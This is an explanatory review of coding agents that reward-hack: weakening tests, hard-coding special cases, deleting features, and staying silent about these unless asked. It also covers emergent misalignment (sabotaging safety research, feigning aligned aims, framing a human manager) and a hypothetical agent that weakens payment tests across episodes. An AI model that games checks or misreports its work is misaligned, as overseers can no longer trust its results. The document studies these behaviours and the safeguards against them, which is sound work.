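The agent also attempted 30 of the problems in their original, solvable form, and it passed 28 or 29 whichever sentence it saw. The sentences therefore did not obviously reduce its performance on solvable problems, though a test of 30 problems would detect only a large drop.

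The most effective sentence didn't mention an observer, so the risk of getting caught probably isn't the whole explanation. In another test, Ghosh told the agent that the session was recorded but also gave it a command tool that was supposedly unrecorded. The agent hacked four of the 60 problems and wrote none of those hacks with that tool. In 16 of 55 hacks, the agent wrote the special case before it had run any tests, so a warning that appears only after a failed test would come too late for those.

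Every hack in these runs was a special case in a single function, which the most effective instruction specifically prohibited. That instruction might work less well against weakened tests or suppressed errors. Instructions also seem to help less in larger codebases. In *ImpossibleBench*, strict wording almost eliminated GPT-5's hacking of contest problems but reduced it only from 66% to 54% on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

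The *ImpossibleBench* instructions banned all changes to tests. In ordinary work, this ban would stop an agent from updating the discount test after the shop raised its threshold. A better rule might allow the change if the agent cites the new requirement, but neither study tested such a rule.

### A way to report a broken test

An agent that finds a faulty test may see no way to finish the task except to hack the test. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave agents a tool for reporting the fault to someone else. The study used the nine ambiguous problems from *EvilGenie*, all of which have faulty tests. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition.

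| What the agents had | Runs with a hack |
|---|---|
| Neither a reporting tool nor a policy | 23.6% |
| One line in the instructions against hacking | 16.9% |
| A reporting tool | 15.0% |
| A written policy against hacking | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

The reporting tool and the policy each reduced hacking on their own, the policy more than the tool, and combining them reduced it the most. With both, six of the eight models stopped hacking altogether, and all the remaining hacks came from the two Gemini models. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked more than usual when it had only the tool or only the policy. The combination didn't measurably change how many problems the agents solved or what the runs cost.

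It is unclear how much of the tool's effect came from the tool itself, because the instructions that introduced it also told agents that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests". Gomez also counted any edit to a test file as a hack, but the agent submitted a correct solution in 70 of the 95 runs with such an edit. Some of those edits may have been repairs, so the rates don't directly measure how often agents damaged code.

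Of the 154 reports that agents filed, 153 identified the real fault. But agents had the reporting tool only on problems that contained a fault, so the study can't show how often they would blame a sound test. Each false report would take up a maintainer's time. The tool is also less useful when an agent fails because the task is hard, since there is no faulty test to report.

*ImpossibleBench* tested a simpler version, in which an agent could end its run by asking for human help. GPT-5's hacking rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while performance on solvable tasks dropped relatively little. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, so a project should check that its own agent uses the option.

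Model developers can act even earlier, during training. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team penalised runs that matched a list of suspicious actions and updated the list as new ones appeared. Passes that involved such actions fell from 28.57% to 0.56% on average across three benchmarks. But the same monitoring system determined the penalties and measured the results, so it could have missed hacks that the model had learned to carry out in other ways. The penalties mainly targeted searches for an existing fix, so the results provide little evidence about weakened tests.

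### Tests the agent cannot edit

The most direct protection against test weakening is to run the original tests, even if the agent has edited its copies. In the shop example, CI could take the discount test from the main branch instead of the pull request. If an agent had changed the expected total from 135 to 150, the original test would still fail. The settings that control which tests run need the same protection.

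*ImpossibleBench* showed that protected tests don't stop special-casing. They also can't expose a suppressed error if the original test checks only that the checkout finishes.

The main drawback of banning edits to test files is that many legitimate tasks involve such edits. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the tasks asked for new tests. Protecting only existing tests would allow this work, but someone would still have to approve changes to those tests when requirements change.

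A project can also let the agent edit tests and flag only suspicious edits. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) flags an edit if an existing test loses all of its original assertion lines or if the agent adds a skip marker to it. The rules exclude tests the agent wrote, and unclear cases are set aside for review. Taken literally, the first rule would flag the change from 135 to 150, because the discount test has only one assertion. It would miss the same change in a test that kept another original assertion. It would also flag the edit if the shop had changed its prices, so a reviewer should check the requirement before rejecting a flagged edit.

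Protection rules can be too broad in other ways. In *VerifierBench* (2026), models write programs that check agents' work. For one Django task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a rule meant to protect the tests, but it rejected any patch that changed a file called `__init__.py`. Ordinary Python source files can have that name, so the rule would have rejected legitimate repairs without running them.

### Held-out tests

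Teams can also require code to pass hidden tests before it is merged. If the agent can see only the test on an order of 150, a hidden test on an order of 160 will expose code that special-cases 150. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends running hidden tests in a separate environment that the agent can't read.

The table applies three of these safeguards to edits in the shop, where the threshold is still wrongly set at 200.

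| Agent's edit | Original tests restored | Hidden test on an order of 160 | Flag for lost assertions and skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the expected total to 150 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Skips the discount test | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Adds a special case for 150 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Charges zero for the unlisted lamp | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A hidden test for missing prices could catch the free lamp, but someone would have to think of writing it. Hidden tests also take work to write and maintain, and when one fails, the agent has less information to help it fix the code legitimately. Keeping ordinary tests visible and hiding a smaller set should reduce the performance loss that *ImpossibleBench* found when it hid every test.

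### Checks for deleted features

An agent can also clear a complaint by deleting the code that caused it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured this with 25 pull requests containing a total of 31 planted defects, and five correct pull requests. Each pull request added a small feature to one of ten open-source projects. Most of the defects broke a project rule, such as a ban on database code depending on a web page, so the project's tests would usually have missed them.

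Claude Code attempted each pull request five times with each of three models. In some runs it received only an instruction to review the changes and fix any problems. In others it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that gave the location of each defect and the goal of the repair. CodeAssure could also warn the agent when it removed a file the pull request had added. Wynter ran the experiment with and without this check.

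The table shows how many of 125 runs on the defective pull requests cleared the defects by removing the new feature.

| Model | No checker | Checker without deletion check | Checker with deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The middle column shows the danger of measuring only whether a complaint has gone away. Compared with runs that had no checker, Sonnet removed the feature almost as often when the checker lacked the deletion check, and Haiku removed it more often. With the deletion check on, the share of runs with a repair that compiled and kept the feature rose from 54% to 69% for Haiku and from 70% to 90% for Sonnet. Fable's share rose from 85% to 93%, but that difference could be due to chance.

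Nine runs still ended with the feature removed. In six, the checker reported the deletion but the agent didn't restore the file. In two, the checker failed to report it, for reasons Wynter is still investigating. In the last, the agent emptied the file without deleting it. The checker also missed smaller removals. In eight Python runs, the agent deleted a validation step but kept the file containing it. The checker would also miss the removal of the shop's discount, which takes up only two lines of a function.

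An incomplete list of findings can also mislead an agent. In one pull request, four calls to a function were broken and the checker reported only one. Haiku fixed only the reported call in four of its five runs with the checker, but fixed all four calls in every run without it.

The deletion check made each change 13% to 42% more expensive, because agents did more work to keep the feature. The correct repair always kept the feature, so the experiment didn't measure how often the check would get in the way of an intended deletion. The checker raised no false alarms in 75 runs on the five correct pull requests. Agents without it edited the code in most runs, and Fable deleted a working feature in five of 25. Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure, and the same team built the scoring program, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

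### Asking the agent what it did

The one-sentence notices in *Truthgate* deterred hacks. Ghosh also tested methods that could only reveal hacks, because they were used after the agent had finished. When asked for a final report that included anything the user should know, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 hacked runs. Without a request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of the 52 special cases they made. Requiring a report with each pull request adds little work and could expose these changes, though an agent trying to get its work merged might disclose less.

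A language model acting as a judge also found all 55 hacks and flagged five of 202 honest runs. Fixed rules applied to a record of the agent's actions, which the agent couldn't edit, found only 27 hacks. But the record showed things that the final files didn't, including a few runs in which the agent changed a test and then restored it. Such an edit does no lasting harm to the code, though it may affect how much a maintainer trusts the rest of the work.

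The detection rate will probably fall below 100% in larger projects. Earlier judges in *ImpossibleBench* caught 86% to 89% of hacks on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, where an agent could give a plausible excuse for code that contradicted the request.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Once code is in use, mutation testing can find tests that no longer check anything. A program creates a "mutant" by making a small change to the software, then runs the tests. The mutant is "killed" if any test fails. It survives if every test passes, which means the suite did not detect the change.

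Suppose the shop's function now has the correct threshold of 100. The original test and a weakened version each take two lines:

```python
def test_discount():
    assert total(150) == 135

def test_discount():
    total(150)
```

Both versions run the same lines of the function, so coverage is identical. Three mutants reveal the difference:

| Change to the function | New total for an order of 150 | Original test | Weakened test |
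|---|---|---|---|
| `amount >= 100` becomes `amount < 100` | 150 | Fails | Passes |
| `amount * 0.9` becomes `amount / 0.9` | 166.67 | Fails | Passes |
| `amount >= 100` becomes `amount > 100` | 135 | Passes | Passes |

The original test kills two of the three mutants, and the weakened test kills none. The third mutant survives both tests because neither checks an order of exactly 100. Adding an assertion that such an order costs 90 would kill it.

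*MuMuTestUp* (2026) uses the same distinction to guide agents, treating a surviving mutant as a sign of a weak assertion if the tests run the mutated line, and of a missing test if they don't. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gives an example from the document manager paperless-ngx. GPT-5.4 wrote a test whose main assertion was that a function for handling incoming mail returned zero. The test still passed when the researchers replaced the entire function with `return 0`.

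Mutation testing doesn't check whether an expected value is right. Suppose the shop's discount threshold is still wrongly set at 200 and an agent has changed the expected total to 150. A mutant that reverses the comparison would charge the correct price of 135 for that order, so the false test would fail, which would raise the mutation score. Mutation testing makes a special case easier to notice, because mutants of the general discount rule would survive if the only test used an order of 150.

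Agents' tests often do reasonably well by this measure. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), tests that agents wrote or edited killed 68.1% of 1,962 mutants of the code the agents had changed. The benchmark's hidden tests killed 77.1%, and the old versions of the test files that the agents edited killed 45.6%. The agents therefore strengthened those tests overall, although they may have weakened individual ones.

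Surviving mutants also show where a suite needs better tests. In *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large software changes, the original tests killed 61% of 1,688 mutants. After agents wrote tests aimed at the survivors, the combined suite killed 96%.

### What mutation testing costs

Every mutant needs a fresh run of the relevant tests. If a program yields 500 mutants and its test suite takes four minutes, running the suite on every mutant takes about 33 hours on one machine. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) explains that this was impractical for Google's codebase of two billion lines. Google's system instead creates mutants only on lines that a proposed change adds or modifies, and shows some of the surviving mutants to the change's author and reviewers.

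That saves a lot of computing, but it can miss weakened tests. If an agent removes the assertion from the discount test and leaves the function alone, the pull request contains no changed program lines to mutate. A project could instead mutate the code that the edited test covers and run the old and new versions of the test. If the old version kills a mutant that the new one misses, the edit has weakened the test.

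Some surviving mutants are false alarms because they behave exactly like the original program. If every order amount in the shop is a whole number, changing `amount >= 100` to `amount > 99` makes no difference, and no test can kill the mutant. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates that these equivalent mutants make up between 4% and 39% of all mutants.

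Other mutants do change the program, but in ways that aren't worth testing, such as how much memory a list reserves at the start. Google's developers initially judged 15% of the reported mutants useful. Petrović and colleagues raised that share to 89% by filtering out kinds of mutant that developers had rejected. Filtering matters because a developer needs several minutes to assess each mutant.

Meta reduces this work by asking engineers to review new tests instead of mutants. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plants faults related to a particular concern, such as privacy, and writes tests to catch them. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed. A rule that kept only tests that add line coverage would have discarded nearly half of the 571 tests the system produced.

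If a project required agents to kill every mutant, they would have to write tests for the unhelpful ones too. Petrović and colleagues warn that such tests can tie the software to details of its current design. The tests then fail when a developer makes a harmless improvement, and the next agent has to decide whether to change them.

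## Whether harm can build up without a goal

Safeguards such as mutation testing take regular work, and a project that neglects them keeps most of the weakened tests and special cases its agents leave behind. Over several years the damage might become serious, although no agent ever planned further than its current task. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Agents make reward hacks in separate episodes, without a shared plan.
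2. People merge some of these hacks.
3. A merged hack stays in the code unless someone notices it and acts, or later work happens to replace it.
4. The hacks that stay make later work worse, or make later hacks more likely.

If all four are true, harm can build up even though no agent pursues a goal from one episode to the next. How much harm results depends on how fast agents add hacks and how fast people remove them, and nobody has measured either rate.

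### How well the evidence supports each premise

Agents almost certainly make hacks in separate episodes. The agents in *ImpossibleBench* kept no memory between tasks, and many still got around false tests. The lack of shared memory suggests that they had no shared plan, but the experiments didn't test this. Better models alone may not solve the problem. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning "becomes harder as models advance".

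The evidence on merging is indirect. Milanese and colleagues found that some tests in merged agent-supported work had lost their oracles, though some of those edits were probably harmless. Banik and colleagues found that maintainers merged most of the agent pull requests whose tests had only weak oracles, so a weak test clearly doesn't prevent a merge. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many faulty patches when they read them closely, but many agent changes are never read that closely. The premise requires only that some hacks get through review, which would be false only if review were almost perfect.

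Nobody has tracked known hacks after merging, so the argument that they stay in the code relies on studies of how people and agents treat tests in general. Rahman and colleagues found that lines in test files change more slowly than other lines, and Shang and colleagues found that agents miss most of the outdated tests that still pass. Milanese and colleagues cite two further findings. Levin and Yehudai studied 61 Java projects and found that half of them touched tests in fewer than a quarter of their bug-fixing commits, so most bug fixes in those projects gave nobody a reason to open a test file. Sawada and others found that agent-generated files are maintained less often than human-written code, which could mean either that the files needed less work or that people were leaving their faults unfixed.

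The last premise combines two claims, that agent code makes later work worse and that leftover hacks cause more hacks, and only one has to be true. Some evidence supports the first. Xia and Miller linked agent code to more bug fixes, both in its own lines and across the project in the following month, although their results are not about hacks in particular. The evidence for the second comes from experiments. Sun and colleagues showed that agents copy security faults from nearby code, and Hu and colleagues showed that some models copy hacks presented as a teammate's successful work. Neither team used weakened tests left in an ordinary repository.

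### Three meanings of "goal"

An agent that hacks a test plainly has a goal of some kind, so the phrase "without a goal" needs explaining.

An agent's goal can last for only one episode. When an agent changes the expected total in the online shop's discount test, it is trying to make that test pass, and that goal ends with the episode.

A model can also have a disposition, a tendency to act the same way in similar conditions. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 got around tests in different ways, and each did so across many unrelated tasks. All copies of a model share its dispositions, so a thousand agents running the same model can weaken tests in the same way without communicating.

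When one model writes several of a project's checks, its dispositions affect all of them, so the checks are less independent than they look. Suppose three tests should each catch a bug that prices an unlisted lamp at zero, and each has a 5% chance of being hollow, meaning that it passes despite the bug. If those chances are independent, all three tests are hollow in 1 case in 8,000. If one model wrote all three and tends to make them either all good or all hollow, the chance is close to 1 in 20.

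Finally, an agent might pursue a goal across episodes, acting now to help itself or another agent do something later. For example, it might weaken a passing payment test so that a later agent could divert money unnoticed. Signs of this would include edits that the current task didn't require, messages left for later agents, and attempts to undo a maintainer's repair. Most experiments on hacking record only whether an agent got past a check during one task, so they would miss these signs.

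Weakened tests can accumulate even if each agent's goals last for only one episode, because CI blocks edits that tighten tests more often than edits that loosen them. Without this filter, edits with no common purpose might strengthen tests as often as they weaken them. But when an agent makes a test stricter and the code fails it, the work stops until someone deals with the failure, whereas a looser test that the code passes lets the work go ahead. The edits that reach the main branch therefore lean towards looser tests, even if no agent prefers them, and the tests stay weak unless someone restores them.

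The three kinds of goal also call for different remedies. A maintainer can fix a single episode by restoring the test. A disposition has to be changed in training or held back with instructions, because otherwise the next copy of the model will do the same thing. If an agent had pursued a goal across episodes, maintainers would have to re-examine all of its work, including what looked honest.

### Additive and self-reinforcing build-up

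Leftovers can build up in two ways. In additive build-up, new hacks arrive at a rate that has nothing to do with how many are already there. In self-reinforcing build-up, existing hacks cause further ones. A simple model covers both. Let N be the number of hacks in the code at the start of a month, a the number that arrive independently during the month, r the share of existing hacks that people remove, and c the number of new hacks that each existing one causes. Then

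N next month = N + a + cN − rN.

When c is zero, the build-up is additive. If r is above zero, removals increase with the number of hacks until they match arrivals, and the total levels off at N = a/r. If r is also zero, the total keeps growing. When c is above zero but below r, the total still levels off, at a/(r − c). When c is above r, the total keeps growing, and each month's increase is larger than the last.

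In the next table, the codebase starts clean, and each month people merge ten hacks and remove 5% of the existing ones. All the inputs are invented.

| New hacks caused each month by every 100 existing ones | After one year | After five years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 191 | Levels off at 200 |
| 2 | 102 | 280 | Levels off at 333 |
| 6 | 127 | 817 | Keeps growing |

After one year the three cases differ only slightly, and normal variation between projects could easily hide the difference. Most studies of merged agent code have followed it for a year or less, so they could not have distinguished the cases even if they had counted hacks. A rising total can also be misleading when the project is growing. If the amount of code and the number of hacks both double, a developer is no more likely than before to run into a hack in a given file.

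One hack could lead to another in at least three ways. An agent may copy it. A weakened test may let a later hack go unnoticed, which lowers r rather than raising c. And a false expected value in a test makes the next agent's correct repair fail, the same condition that led to so much hacking in *ImpossibleBench*. An agent that hacked as often as GPT-5 did there would add a second hack more often than it would remove the first.

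This third route seems the most worrying because the first hack changes the next agent's task, not just its examples. But it operates only when later work touches the faulty rule, and it depends heavily on what the agent can do about that rule. GPT-5 hacked far less often when it could stop and ask for help. A project that gives its agents that option might keep c well below r.

Bad code may also limit its own buildup. If it slows development, as a study of the Cursor editor by He and colleagues suggested, agents also add new hacks more slowly, at least until the project assigns more agents to the work.

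Additive build-up is likely wherever hacks are added faster than people remove them, although nobody has observed their number rising in a real project. For self-reinforcing build-up, the evidence supports only the mechanisms. In Hu and colleagues' chains of agents, hacks persisted mainly on hard problems, so even in the laboratory the feedback was strong enough to sustain them only under some conditions.

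### Decay that nobody intended

Software engineers have described harm of this general kind since the 1970s, when all the contributors were human. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (2013), a review of the research, lists the three laws of software evolution as worded in 1974. Under these laws, a system in use keeps changing, its entropy increases with time unless someone works specifically to maintain or reduce it, and its growth is statistically smooth, although measurements may look random at any one time or place.

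The laws are usually named after the computer scientist Meir Lehman. He and Laszlo Belady restated them in *A model of large program development* (1976), which defines a system's entropy as its "unstructuredness". They described a loop in which a program's new abilities change how people use it, and the new uses create demand for more changes. Programmers also have to keep repairing faults. Each change has its own purpose, and none is meant to make the program harder to understand, but the structure still gets worse.

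This is a good precedent for damage that builds up from separate, well-meant pieces of work. The smooth growth also suggests that a steady trend can come from changes that look unrelated individually. The word "unless" matters too, because teams can hold entropy down by regularly restructuring their code, and should be able to limit hacks by regularly checking their tests.

The comparison fits weakened tests less well than tangled code. A programmer editing a 240-line function notices at once that it is hard to follow, which prompts some of the work needed to improve its structure. A test with a false expected value looks as tidy as a correct one, so teams may do too little of the "specific work" on their tests without knowing it.

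The 1974 wording also suggests a limit on build-up. A system keeps changing "until it becomes more economical to replace it", and a replacement removes old special cases along with everything else. Coding agents may make replacement cheaper and so more frequent. But a team that rewrites the shop's software will probably want the new version to pass the old tests, which would require the new code to produce the false total of 150.

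### Christiano on getting what one measures

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) is the best-known account of an AI catastrophe that doesn't begin with one powerful, malicious system. It describes two scenarios, and only the first resembles the build-up of hacks in codebases.

In that story, machine learning makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure over short periods, but helps far less with goals that are hard to measure. For example, reducing reported crimes is easy to pursue by trial and error, while preventing crime requires understanding what works. Society relies on measurable stand-ins, which over time match what people care about less and less. Police forces might end up suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security.

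For a while, people can improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. Christiano expects the systems eventually to become too complex for people to reason about unaided, so people will rely on systems that also pursue measurable goals to correct them. He thinks there may be no "discrete point" at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because many people really will be getting richer.

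A passing test suite fits this description well, because it is easy to measure today and the code's soundness in two years is not. Hidden tests and mutation testing are improved measures of the sort Christiano has in mind, and a company that asks one agent to review another's work has begun to hand correction over to AI.

The systems in the first story do have goals, however, and pursue them effectively. Christiano writes of "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" whose combined effect opposes large-scale attempts at repair. They don't share an aim of doing harm. Neither do the coding agents, but their combined effect is much weaker. No agent has to resist when a maintainer restores a test, and the old version remains in the repository's history, so it is easier to restore than a society's earlier state.

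The second story depends on systems that seek influence. Training might produce some by accident, because such systems would behave well to gain influence and so score highly. They would remain useful until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, and then stop cooperating. This requires goals that last across episodes, so evidence about leftover hacks provides almost no support for it. Christiano connects the two stories, since influence-seeking systems could take hold in the world the first describes, and he sees no clear line between a stand-in that has broken down and a system that has stopped pursuing it.

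The essay is an argument about the future and contains no measurements. Hacks in codebases are a small example of its first mechanism, but they don't show that the process would continue until people lost control.

### Errors that follow no aim

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took measurements of a related question. They asked whether models fail by consistently producing the same wrong result or by producing different results each time. They ran each model at least 30 times on most tasks and split its error into two parts:

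error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

For example, suppose ten agents independently repair the shop's discount, and each repair scores 1 if it passes a hidden test on an order of 160 and 0 if it fails. If seven pass, the average score is 0.7. The squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which add up to a total error of 0.3. Error-incoherence is 0.21/0.3, or 0.7. If instead all ten agents special-case the order of 150, all ten fail the hidden test. The error is 1 and consists entirely of bias, so error-incoherence is 0.

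The main finding is that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across science questions, SWE-bench coding tasks and safety questions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain the pattern by itself, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same task. Errors were still less consistent in the longer attempts, though average scores were similar. Larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more consistent and sometimes less so.

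Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also observe that variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, much as entropy increases.

This gives the build-up argument less support than it first seems to. The paper supports the general idea that harm doesn't require a stable aim, but it counts reward hacking as bias, because a model that has learned to satisfy a badly chosen reward fails consistently. Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks had no meaningful fault of this kind, and they expect such bias to dominate where the training objective is poor. In their summary, they warn that "coherent pursuit of poorly chosen goals that we trained for remains a problem" and conclude that research on reward hacking becomes relatively more important.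 They also used unit tests to define error in the coding results, so a hack that passed those tests would count as a success.

The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also criticizes the measure, arguing that the technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting and that the paper and its publicity conflate it with the ordinary meaning of the word. The objection is largely fair. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model that fails once in 100 attempts scores 0.99, though few people would call it incoherent. The score also can't show whether an agent pursued a consistent aim within any one attempt. The models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are well behind current ones.

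Leftover hacks therefore fall between the two kinds of failure. They err in the same direction because they come from a consistent disposition, but where they appear in a codebase depends on which tests happened to fail.

### People leave the same leftovers

One objection is that this is ordinary technical debt. People weakened tests and hard-coded results long before coding agents existed, and in the Java projects that Milanese and colleagues studied, people accounted for most of the lost test oracles.

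The objection is right about the mechanism. None of the four premises is true only of AI, and if one were, Lehman's laws would be a poor precedent. But the scale may differ. A company that doubles its pull requests without doubling its reviewers could receive twice as many hacks and catch a smaller share of them, even if its agents were exactly as careful as its programmers. Milanese and colleagues cite a survey by Robbes and others of 128,018 active GitHub repositories, which found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of them by February 2026.

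Programmers and agents may also differ in what they remember. A programmer who skips a test before a release may remember it, feel embarrassed about it or hear about it from a colleague. An agent usually loses its knowledge of the edit when the episode ends. But programmers also forget and change jobs, and a project can require agents to record every skipped test, so this difference isn't fixed. The objection succeeds against the claim that agents have created a new kind of decay, but it doesn't show that existing maintenance habits will cope with more of the old kind.

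### A bad codebase is not a catastrophe

Most of this harm is minor. The shop overcharges some customers, gives away some lamps and pays a developer to find out why. Even a project full of hacks would normally become slow and expensive to change, and its owners could abandon it.

That is a strong reason not to treat codebase decay as a small version of human extinction. The harm depends on what the software controls, so the same edit is more serious in a program that calculates medicine doses, and on how many systems fail together. In Christiano's catastrophe, failures spread from one automated system to another faster than people can recover. Leftover hacks could cause something similar only if they were common in important systems, escaped notice in all of them, and did their damage at about the same time.

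A chain of failures is somewhat more plausible with coding agents than with unrelated human mistakes, because agents share dispositions and many programs use the same libraries. A hack in a date library, for instance, could affect every program that uses it. However, no study of agent-written code has documented such a chain, and ordinary faults tend to surface at different times. The evidence supports concern about rising costs and occasional serious accidents.

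### An agent with a lasting goal could do far more damage

An agent that pursued a harmful goal across episodes would choose its edits deliberately. It could weaken the one test that protects customers' payment details, disguise the change as maintenance, and weaken the test again if someone restored it. Ten edits chosen this way could do more harm than a thousand made wherever a test happened to fail.

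Harm that builds up without a goal is therefore a different problem from a malicious agent, and few leftover hacks in a project do not prove that its agents are trustworthy. Protecting tests and reading diffs carefully help against both problems. A malicious agent could also hide sabotage more easily in a codebase where hollow tests are common, because one more weakened test would look like carelessness. But safeguards designed for careless agents can fail against an agent that looks for ways around them, so it makes sense to plan for the two cases separately.

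### Episodes may be linked by training

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, most directly challenges the claim that the episodes are unconnected. It reported that models which learned to hack coding tasks during training also began, in other settings, to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces a much broader kind. If hacking and sabotage can come from the same training, a weakened test might be a sign of misalignment that extends well beyond one episode.

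Two teams have since tried to reproduce the result on open-weight models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models on programming problems that three known exploits could defeat. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 on 103 contest problems with false tests, based on *ImpossibleBench*.

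| Team | Misalignment outside coding | Effect of telling the model in training that hacking was acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and others | Broad | Prevented it |
| Golechha and colleagues | Present in some models and tests | No measurable benefit |
| Jose and Stastny | Clear increase | Prevented it |

Both teams used a test in which the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its AI trading if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can then invent a violation. Golechha and colleagues had some models learn the exploits from documents. In the worst single run of these models with a table of results, an Olmo model framed the manager 65% of the time. The same model gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of one set of general questions, and its average over all the tests was 12.8%. The largest GPT-OSS model hardly changed when it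 learned the exploits from its prompt.

Jose and Stastny found a more regular pattern. Misalignment rose when a model began to hack and stayed low in runs where it never learned to. When the training prompt described reward hacking as "aligned behavior in this case", the model learned the same hacks without the rise in misalignment. What a model learns from hacking seems to depend partly on whether the training presents the hacking as forbidden.

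They then tried to get the same effect in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to find faults. In conversation, the model expressed this view and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not seen the documents. A developer using this method could therefore believe it had separated hacking from worse behaviour when it had strengthened the link between them.

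These results weaken the assumption that the episodes have nothing in common, but they don't show a plan connecting them. Framing a colleague, like hacking a test, happens within a single scenario. The simplest reading is that training can produce a broad tendency to behave badly. That is more dangerous than a narrow habit of cheating on tests, but it isn't a goal pursued across episodes. The pretence that MacDiarmid and others reported comes closer to such a goal, since a model that hides its aims during training may be protecting them for later.

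An agent's written reasoning may not show whether it has a harmful aim, because it might have one without writing it down. When Golechha and colleagues added a penalty that kept a model close to its original behaviour, the model sometimes hacked while its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. They also saw less misalignment in those runs, and suggest that the model may have memorised the hack without reasoning about it.

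Training can also link episodes without a hidden aim. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and access to the program that checked the answers. The models learned to hack when as little as 1% of the examples in an early stage of training contained hacks, and later reinforcement learning strengthened the habit and spread it to other kinds of task.

Hacks that go unnoticed could therefore become training examples for later agents. Le and colleagues saw the same risk in false benchmark successes. In the experiment, a model directly imitated recorded solutions, and a weakened test somewhere in a large repository would probably have much less influence. If the effect does occur, a hack merged in one project could make hacks more likely in projects that have never shared code with it, and cleaning up a single repository would not stop the feedback.
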